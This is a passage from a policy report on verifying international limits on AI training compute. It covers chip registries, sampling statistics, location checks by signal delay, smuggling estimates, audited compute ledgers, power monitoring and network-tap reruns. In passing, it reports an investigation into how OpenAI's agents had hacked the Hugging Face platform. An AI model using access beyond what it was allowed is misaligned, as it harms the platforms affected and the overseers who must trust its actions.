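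The time available to detect a secret program may also shrink over the life of an agreement. In Gan's model, two countries freeze their AI capabilities while installed compute continues to double every six months. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a secret program would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. In this example, after about 19 months adequate monitoring costs more than the countries would pay, or after about 15 if the leader needs a month to restart its own program. Monitors have less time from the outset if the rivals have equal compute, since a country six months behind can then catch up in 4.4 months.

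These dates come from assumed payoffs and costs, so they aren't forecasts. The direction seems right, though, if chip production continues during a pause. A treaty that also limited chip production would probably leave more time to respond.

### Missed breaches and false accusations

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes two errors an inspector can make: raising an alarm about someone who obeyed the rules, and failing to raise one about someone who broke them. Making a test more sensitive usually reduces missed violations but produces more false alarms.

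When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 data centers, one of which is conducting a forbidden run, with a test that detects 90% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. They can expect about ten false alarms, so an alarm has only about an 8% chance of being correct. If the test wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sites, that chance rises to nearly half. Ansari found no published study that measures the false-positive rate of detecting training from a data center's power consumption, a method that treaty proposals often mention.

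False accusations also weaken the incentive to comply. If an innocent firm or state is punished with probability a, compliance carries an expected loss of aL, and the required detection probability rises to (G + aL) / (G + L). With a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, the required probability rises from 0.25 to 0.325 for the firm and from 0.83 to 0.85 for the state.

A second, closer inspection can remove many of these errors. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) studied how spacecraft could inspect satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. Its design has a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, which would produce at most about ten false alarms. Another spacecraft would examine each flagged satellite from closer range or with a higher radiation dose. For AI, a closer inspection would require more intrusive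 access to a data center, which the host may refuse even if it is innocent.

A false alarm under a reporting trigger may lead to a request for documents and a second calculation, but under a ceiling it could lead a rival to abandon the agreement and resume training. Gan's model leaves out this danger because it assumes that every finding is true. Missed violations are also dangerous. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warned that governments are unlikely to develop other defenses against a threat they wrongly believe a treaty has removed, and that undetectable cheating can encourage more cheating.

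### What verification reveals

A developer can state its training compute without revealing much about its model. To show that it did no other large training run, the developer must also account for what its chips were doing the rest of the time, which is more intrusive. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the declarations would include model parameters, training code, training data and records of use. These are a company's most valuable secrets. Some of the chips may also belong to an army or an intelligence agency.

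Inspections that verify compliance can also reveal information that makes a state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is worst when the information is sensitive and the inspection reveals more than the treaty requires. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because foreign powers could have used what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. One of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system is that inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. The tradeoff disappears if foreign intelligence agencies already know everything an inspection would reveal.

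Even a list of data centers could be sensitive if a military thinks its chips could be targeted. Baker considers this manageable, since nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a list of sites would only help establish where the chips are, and the verifier would still have to find out what they had computed.

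The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits what inspections can expose by forbidding inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training facility. Baker and colleagues would go further and run the checks inside computers that both sides have secured, so that the checks reveal little more than whether a facility complied. Ansari doubts that engineering can remove the conflict entirely and expects states to resist any system that gives foreign governments control over their computing. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They think states can't yet verify rules on data-center computation but could after five years of serious effort.

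### When a ceiling can tolerate gaps

One reply is that a ceiling doesn't need perfect verification. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, total certainty is unobtainable, and the question is "what scale of evasion would be militarily significant?" Harack and colleagues note that states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. But the same governments waited decades for a solution to verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

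The deterrence formula supports this reply for small breaches. If a slightly oversized training run is worth 4 to a state and the sanctions are still 20, a detection probability of 4/24, or about 0.17, is enough to deter it. Larger breaches are more tempting, but they require more chips and electricity, so they should be easier to detect. The size of the largest site someone could hide is therefore crucial. A ceiling can work if the chance of detection rises with the size of the breach at least as fast as the formula requires.

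The reply also holds if the ceiling is far below the level at which training becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues point out that arms reduction treaties have set limits below what states already had, and the ceiling they propose is far below the compute used to train Grok 4. If only models at least as capable as Grok 4 are dangerous, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about four years to train one with 2025 methods. Inspectors could then miss smaller violations without much harm.

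Algorithmic progress reduces this margin. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the same cluster could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in under two months by the third year. Restrictions on research, such as the list of approved techniques in the draft by Scher and colleagues, might slow that progress, but they would need verification too. The ceiling that Aguirre and Miotti favor is only about twice the compute of Grok 4, so even a modest breach could produce a model more capable than any the treaty allows.

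## How can AI chips be counted and tracked?

To work out how much computing capacity a country could be hiding, inspectors need to know how many AI chips it has acquired and how many of those they can account for. The best public figures are estimates that the research group Epoch AI assembles from company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite images. A treaty would need something closer to a ledger, which seems possible because most stages of a chip's life produce a record and a few companies hold the early records.

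### From the factory to the scrap heap

A company such as Nvidia or Google sends its chip design to a foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which prints many copies on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. In the next step, called advanced packaging, each piece is mounted beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip working. After testing, the finished chip often goes to a company that builds servers, and then to the owner of a data center.

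| Stage | Usual record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | the foundry's count of wafers and working chips for each customer | who is really behind the customer |
| Packaging and testing | finished chips, memory stacks used, serial numbers | where each chip goes next |
| First sale | the designer's invoice | the final owner, if the buyer builds servers |
| Export | customs declarations | often the exact model and number of chips |
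| Installation | the data center's inventory | chips in storage or at another site |
| Resale | a contract between buyer and seller | whether anyone else will hear of it |
| Scrapping | the owner's write-off, perhaps a recycler's receipt | whether the chip still works |

Records become less informative after the first sale. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, so a chip can enter the sales figures months before it reaches a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. Most of the other 4 to 8 million were presumably on their way to legitimate owners, but a diverted chip would look much the same in these records.

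Scrapping is another weak point. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, which makes little difference to a market estimate because most of the stock is recent. Retired chips would matter more under a treaty, because owners could report working chips as scrapped. If owners wrote off 1% of 20 million chips in a year, 200,000 working chips could go untracked unless someone watched the chips being destroyed.

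### Counting where the supply chain is narrow

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility. They think this is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic (the part of the chip that does the calculating) and dominates CoWoS, the packaging method that leading AI chips use. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory except for a small Chinese supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on wafers. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at these companies as a last resort.

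AI chips are probably better counted at the packaging and memory stages than at the foundry. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The rest of the logic went into phones and other products. An error of 1% in the count of advanced logic would equal about 8% of what these four companies used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* adds that logic wafers, packaging and memory have all been scarce since 2023, so a large unexplained order should stand out.

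Inspectors could also check one supplier's records against another's. An H100 uses five stacks of memory. If memory makers shipped five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported 950,000 finished chips, the other 250,000 stacks would need an explanation, such as spoiled parts or 50,000 unreported chips.

A factory can count its chips accurately without knowing who ends up with them. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, despite US restrictions. TSMC would have known how many chips it made, but not that Huawei was getting them.

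### Does Chinese production change this?

China is building its own chip supply chain, and Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030, although Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind.

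A regulator interested in the largest American developers can ignore a share this small, but a treaty body can't, because 4% of every ten million H100-equivalents that Nvidia sells is 400,000, enough for 40 clusters of 10,000. A ceiling would therefore need monitors at Chinese plants from the start, and those plants will matter more later in the decade.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for the next few years because such plants are too large and complex, so monitors would know where to go. Their analysis assumes that tracking works inside each country. It doesn't cover the harder, political problem of how the United States and China would check each other's records.

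### How many chips exist and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, used Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is lower, since one of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the H100-equivalents, or 78%, to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

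Locating AI chips is harder than identifying their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that identified facilities held 15% of the 20.2 million, but that percentage was already out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 compared about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites with a world total of roughly 15 million. According to Epoch AI, the located share had risen to 26% by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a share of 44% in September, across 86 sites. On December 3, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

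A small research group working mostly from public sources has located nearly half of the world's AI compute, mainly by searching more widely. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site the group tracks, Colossus 2, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts. The sites the group hasn't found are likely to be smaller and more obscure, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

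Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the American companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held over 70% of AI compute at the end of 2025, with Google alone holding about a quarter. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Owners of the rest include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. A list of owners doesn't show who is training models, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips.

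These estimates are good enough to show which companies matter, but not to find a missing cluster. Most of the sales figures have confidence intervals that span about a factor of two. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction that removed around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, from the estimated total. Epoch AI hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated both that category and the total. The error was equivalent to about a hundred clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. The stock is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

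### What a registry needs

A registry would list each chip instead of estimating the total. Each entry would need at least a serial number, the chip's model, its owner and its location. The packaging plant or the designer could create the entry when the chip passes its final test. A number printed on the casing is easy to copy, so the registry would be more reliable if the chip could also prove its identity electronically.

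Every sale or move would then require a transfer report, preferably from both sides. If a seller reports sending 1,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 900, the authority can spot the discrepancy without an inspection and investigate it. Owners would also report failed and scrapped chips. They would have to submit an inventory of chips already in use when the registry opens, which the authority could compare with the designers' sales records.

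The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how such a comparison works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's survey of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving a gap of about 50,000. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. A registry would have required Megaspeed to report where they were.

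Someone also has to remain responsible for a chip after it has changed owners several times. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, the chip designers, or a trusted third party. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) sets out a more modest first step, which is to add a notification requirement for AI chips to US export regulations.

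Inspectors could begin counting AI chips without new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research suggests that inspectors visit data centers to count chips and look for tampering, perhaps on terms like those of the START nuclear treaties. MIRI says these visits could start almost immediately if governments granted access. It recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

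### How many chips to check

Nobody can inspect 20 million chips one by one, so inspectors would pick entries from the registry at random and ask to see the chips. Suppose a fraction f of the registered chips is missing. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is where it should be, and n checks all do so with probability (1 − f)^n. Hence:

probability of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

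If 1% of the chips in a registry are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of detecting at least one missing chip. That chance is nearly the same whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or 20 million, provided that 1% are missing.

Violating a treaty takes a certain number of chips, regardless of the size of the world's stock. For a 95% chance of finding a gap, inspectors need roughly 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of chips missing, so they need more checks as that fraction falls. The table assumes a registry of 20 million H100s and shows how long the missing chips would take to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization.

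| Chips missing | Share of registry | Checks for a 95% chance | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | about 300 | 3.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | about 6,000 | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | about 60,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.0005% | about 600,000 | 290 days |

Carrying out 6,000 checks across many countries would be a large but reasonable undertaking, while 600,000 would probably require automation. The number of checks needed also grows with the total number of chips. If the registry expanded to 50 million chips, finding a gap of 10,000 would take 15,000 checks.

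Inspectors need fewer checks if they have some idea where to look. If they suspected that the 10,000 missing chips came from the 3.36 million held by smaller and unknown owners, they could check only that group. If they were right, 0.3% of the group's chips would be missing, and about 1,000 checks would be enough. A cheat who knew this would try to take chips from the large companies instead.

The formula also assumes that a check never fails. If an owner could fool inspectors in half of the checks, say by presenting another chip with a copied serial number, the inspectors would need to make twice as many. They would also have to visit different sites at about the same time, or the owner could move chips from one to the next.

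Clerical errors would complicate the results. With 10,000 chips missing from 20 million, a sample of 6,000 would contain three of them on average. If clerks had entered the wrong location for 0.1% of all chips, the same sample would also contain about six of those errors. Inspectors would have to follow up all nine, and they still wouldn't know where the missing chips had gone. Sampling also can't reveal a chip that never entered the registry.

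### Checking location by signal delay

A cheaper way to check many chips is to ask each one to answer a signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers at known places around the world. A landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip replies, and the server measures how long this takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the reply time gives a maximum distance:

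maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometers, so it can't be in China. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, so the chip is usually much closer than that. Satellite navigation would be simpler, but its signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and an attacker can fake them.

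A chip can't make its reply arrive early, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, because the chip may have delayed the reply or the network may have been busy. The verifier must also confirm which chip replied, normally using a secret key stored inside it. MIRI warns that current chips' security wouldn't stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. The attacker could then install the key in another device near the landmark, and that device would answer on time while the real chip was used somewhere else.

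The estimated cost of verifying chips' locations has risen as researchers have looked more closely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET now calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and its preferred system also includes physical inspections to follow up leads and an independent operator for the servers.

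CSET compared methods on accuracy, security, and whether regulators can verify the results and repeat the check. It rated signal delay above other remote location methods, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in their chips. CSET considered only physical inspections similarly feasible, but signal delay costs less and is easier to scale to more chips. CSET recommends letting companies try different approaches before the government requires any of them. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but believes the debate has given too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

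The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular location checks. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its chips can already collect the necessary data but resisted endorsing the bill.

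Tracking chips would be harder under a treaty than under export controls. To enforce export controls, it may be enough to know that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China. Under a treaty's compute ceiling, inspectors would want to know whether a chip in China was in its declared building or in a warehouse across town. Even a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds only shows that the chip is within 15 kilometers of the landmark, so the landmark would have to be practically inside the data center. The attacker might also be a government with its own chip engineers, and MIRI thinks today's chips would fail in that case.

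### What smuggling says about tracking in practice

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smuggling has continued. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's total compute.

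Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first added up alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about undetected trade. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about 25% of diverted compute, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

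Customs records also suggest that chips are leaking to China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Comparing the records could have revealed this gap, though perhaps only after the chips had arrived.

One-off inspections haven't always helped. A broker calling himself William told reporters that a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless includes the order's 2,400 chips in its table of alleged smuggling.

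This is a poor record, but it mostly reflects tracking without a registry. Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates would be hard to overlook in a system that recorded every chip and regularly checked a sample. If 3% of registered chips were missing, about 100 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The smugglers were also mostly private intermediaries, and selling the chips inside China isn't illegal. A treaty that China had joined could require it to investigate such sales, but a government that wanted to cheat could protect the sellers.

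The newest American rule, an interim rule that the Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026, adds more checks before AI chips are sold abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It tightens controls on chips for third-party data centers and requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country such as China owns or controls them. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licenses because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licenses.

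It is too early to know whether the rule will reduce smuggling. Customer checks should make front companies harder to use, but a license mainly controls the first sale, and a chip can still disappear after delivery. The choice of countries suggests that the department has learned where chips tend to go missing, but smugglers can use the same list to route their orders through other countries.

### What each kind of rule could use now

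A reporting regime could use much of this immediately. Regulators could ask chip designers for their largest customers and compare that list with the developers and cloud companies that have reported. Five companies own most of the compute, so the first round would involve little paperwork. An error of several percent in the world total or a few thousand missing chips wouldn't matter. A duty to notify an authority of large sales would keep the list current. Regulators would still need cloud records to connect the chips with the developers who rent them, but they wouldn't need a serial number for every chip or an inspector at a Chinese factory.

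A ceiling needs both, along with transfer reports for every chip, proof of scrapping and location checks that a government can't fake. In-person counts could begin as soon as the parties agreed to them, but secure location checks depend on better chips. New chips are easier to register because inspectors can record each one before it leaves the packaging plant. Chips already sold are harder because the registry would depend on their owners' opening declarations. If the owners left out 1% of 20 million chips, no later transfer report or random check of the registry would reveal the missing 200,000.

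## How can inspectors check what a known data center is computing?

Inspectors can check what a data center is computing by examining the company's records, then the building, then the power lines and network cables, and finally samples of the data itself. Each step gives better evidence but costs more and exposes more of the owner's secrets.

### Auditing a company's own ledger

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents this as a first step toward "pacing", or deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. An auditor would have to establish that the compute it can see was used as the company claims, and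 that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a customer's job, it would include the model, the number of tokens and the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that its data won't be kept.

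The company would then convert the hours into a common unit and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to such "capabilities" research, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer work that later feeds into training, 4% to screening for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. Every two weeks, the company might publish these figures and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

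An auditor could start by checking whether a company's log accounts for all its available chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its log, including idle time, adds up to 31 million, it has to explain the other 2.6 million. How the company classifies its work is harder to check, since the same experiment can improve both a model's safety and its abilities. Dean and Larsen also worry about work that a company does on someone else's chips. They point out that both kinds of error can occur without anyone explicitly lying.

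Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version of their proposal could verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. No company has yet tested that figure in practice, and in the blog version of the proposal (2026) they say they aren't very confident in any given detail. They suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is six percentage points, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%.

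An error of this size matters much more under a ceiling on training compute than under a reporting trigger. Six percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is about 100,000. At 40% utilization, that many would take about seven hours to pass 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and about four weeks to pass 10^26 FLOP. An audited ledger would therefore be a big improvement on self-reporting under a trigger, but it couldn't enforce a low ceiling by itself.

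Auditors would also need common rules and independent funding. CSET points out that compute has no equivalent of the accounting standards that let investors compare companies' finances. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR relied on computing credits that OpenAI paid for when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The same article reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI labs agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Monitoring a model's safety differs from auditing a compute ledger, though the same firms might eventually do both.

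### Inspectors and cameras in the building

On-site inspectors can check some of the ledger themselves by counting chips and looking for undeclared cables. Cameras can cover the doors and server halls between counts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a draft design for an agreement between rival states, assumes constant monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch. Under this design, inspectors would also examine a random sample of the monitoring devices for tampering.

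An inspector standing next to a rack can't see whether the chips are doing training or inference. Inspectors are much better at confirming that chips are switched off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying workloads aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers restart for permitted work.

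In a data center that stays on, inspectors could concentrate on the biggest jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests sorting jobs by compute and auditing whether the largest are for capabilities research. A job that uses 50 H100s for a day at 40% utilization performs under 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the lower threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could ignore such jobs unless many of them belonged to one larger run. But the list of jobs comes from the owner's software, so inspectors need some way to check it.

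### Measuring the power supply

Inspectors can measure electricity relatively easily without touching the chips. They can use a meter on the main supply to estimate a rough upper limit on how much computing a hall is doing. At 700 watts per H100, a hall that draws 7 megawatts can't be running much more than 10,000 of them at full power.

More detailed measurements may also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Power use during inference depends on when customers send requests, so it is usually less regular. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used an AI model to analyze records of chips' power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The analysis classified the chips' work as training or inference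 and estimated the size of the model being trained or run.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a more specific check that compares the electric current flowing into a chip with a reference recording of the work its owner has declared. The check can fail if the reference is corrupt, so the verifier needs a trustworthy way to make one. The study measured detection and false alarms for individual chips, but a data center with thousands of chips and many users would be a harder test. Ansari's point that nobody has published a false-positive rate for a whole facility still seems true.

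Power sensors reveal few secrets, which should make them easier for states to accept. But they can't show which model is running or what the output is for, and an owner who knows about the sensors can change how the chips draw power. They are probably most useful for choosing which racks to examine more closely.

### Recording the traffic and rerunning a sample

A network tap gives much stronger evidence because it records the data going into and out of the machines. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that taps can be fitted to any existing AI data center. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them to meet legal requirements. In an AI treaty, the verifier would use the recordings to check that declared computations really happened:

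1. **Draw a boundary.** The parties choose a group of machines, perhaps a few hundred chips for inference, and make sure that every cable crossing the boundary has a tap.
2. **Record and commit.** The tap copies the traffic and calculates a hash of each small batch. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if any of the data changes, and nobody can work back from it to the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data and notes what each part of it is.
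3. **Draw a sample.** Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The owner couldn't have predicted the choice and can't substitute other data, because the hashes wouldn't match.
4. **Rerun the work.** The owner enters the data into a sealed group of computers inside the data center, along with the model and settings it says it used. These computers repeat the calculation.
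5. **Compare the results.** If the new output matches the recorded one, the verifier learns that the sample passed and nothing else.

Suppose the record contains a customer's question and a 500-token answer. The sealed computers receive the question, run the declared model and compare their answer with the recorded one. If the original machines had used a different model, or had sent out part of a training run labeled as an answer, the rerun's output would almost certainly not match the record.

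If the owner can't produce the data behind a hash, the owner fails the check. A mismatch in the output is more ambiguous, because it could come from a false declaration, a software error or a faulty chip. The parties would need to test the system beforehand to learn how often innocent mismatches occur.

Inspectors need to rerun only a random sample of the data center's outputs. If 3,000 reruns produce no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the outputs are false, however large the data center is. The formula is the same as for a chip registry.

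Two rival states would also have to agree on whose computers do the checking. Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to build an advanced chip that both would trust, since a manufacturer can hide a flaw that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal. In the design, each side supplies its own computer, ideally alongside one from a third party. All the computers receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless their results match. The parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibers, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

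The fast AI chips that repeat the calculation don't need to be trustworthy either. A small, secure computer gives them the input but not the answer the owner claimed, so a compromised chip has to do the calculation instead of copying that answer.

### Getting the same answer twice

Reruns are difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, and different setups can add the parts in different orders. Two setups can therefore produce slightly different numbers and, occasionally, a different word in a model's output.

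To repeat a calculation exactly, the verifier needs to know the type of chip, the model's parameters, the software versions, how the owner divided the work among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya argues that only the number of requests processed together changes during inference, so recording it takes very little effort. In a proof of concept, Cankaya reproduced the exact output of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with software that imitates the order in which the original calculation added numbers. The software hasn't been optimized for speed.

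Making computation reproducible may add little overhead during normal operation. The AI company Thinking Machines reports an overhead of about 5%, and DeepSeek describes its overhead as minimal. Inspectors could also allow small differences between the two outputs. DiFR, a method for checking inference, compares them statistically, so it can tolerate rounding errors but still detect a change in the model.

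A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable software component could break exact reruns, and that every update could introduce one. After Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results, the commenter accepted the point for inference but not for training. Each training step depends on the state from the previous step, so a verifier can't rerun a step from the middle of a run unless the owner saved that state.

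### Separating inference from training

Inference doesn't change a model's parameters, so a verifier can ask the owner to register a fixed copy of the model and the code that runs it. Every output should then follow from that copy and a customer's request. The owner might still train something inside the data center, but it couldn't send out the new parameters, or anything produced with them, without creating traffic that the verifier couldn't reproduce by rerunning the registered model on the same requests.

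This assumes that the registered program only does inference. A verifier that can read the program can try to check this, but code can be deliberately confusing, and someone may invent a kind of training that the verifier doesn't recognize. In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require reading the program. They divide the traffic into separate tasks and limit each task's input size, output size and the compute it needs.

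For example, a request of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. An inspector can reproduce the answer with only those 2 megabytes, the registered model and a modest amount of compute. Training a model on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much data and compute, so it would exceed the limits if the owner declared it as one task.

An input limit would also catch an owner who instead tried to divide the training into small steps, each with as little text as an ordinary request. Each step needs the current parameters and other records of the training so far. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, these would amount to roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, millions of times the size of the request. The argument looks strong because the gap is so large, but the proposal is recent and has had little outside scrutiny.

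Even if inspectors could perfectly distinguish training from inference, ordinary inference in a monitored data center could produce training material for a run somewhere else, because developers now train models partly on text that other models generate. Dean and Larsen's ledger has a separate category for customer work that feeds into training, but a rerun would show only that the text came from the registered model.

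Checks on permitted training are harder to engineer than checks on inference, because either the boundary must surround every chip in the run, which may mean the whole cluster, or the taps must record the much heavier traffic between racks. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. States enforcing a ceiling could follow this order by allowing only inference in most data centers and confining approved training to a few sites with resident inspectors, whereas a reporting trigger would need few of these measures.

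### Limiting cables and wiping memory

States could also make known data centers physically worse at training. Racks of AI chips usually have two networks. One carries requests and answers, while a much faster one lets racks exchange the corrections they calculate during training. Inspectors could have operators remove the faster network and limit the speed of the other.

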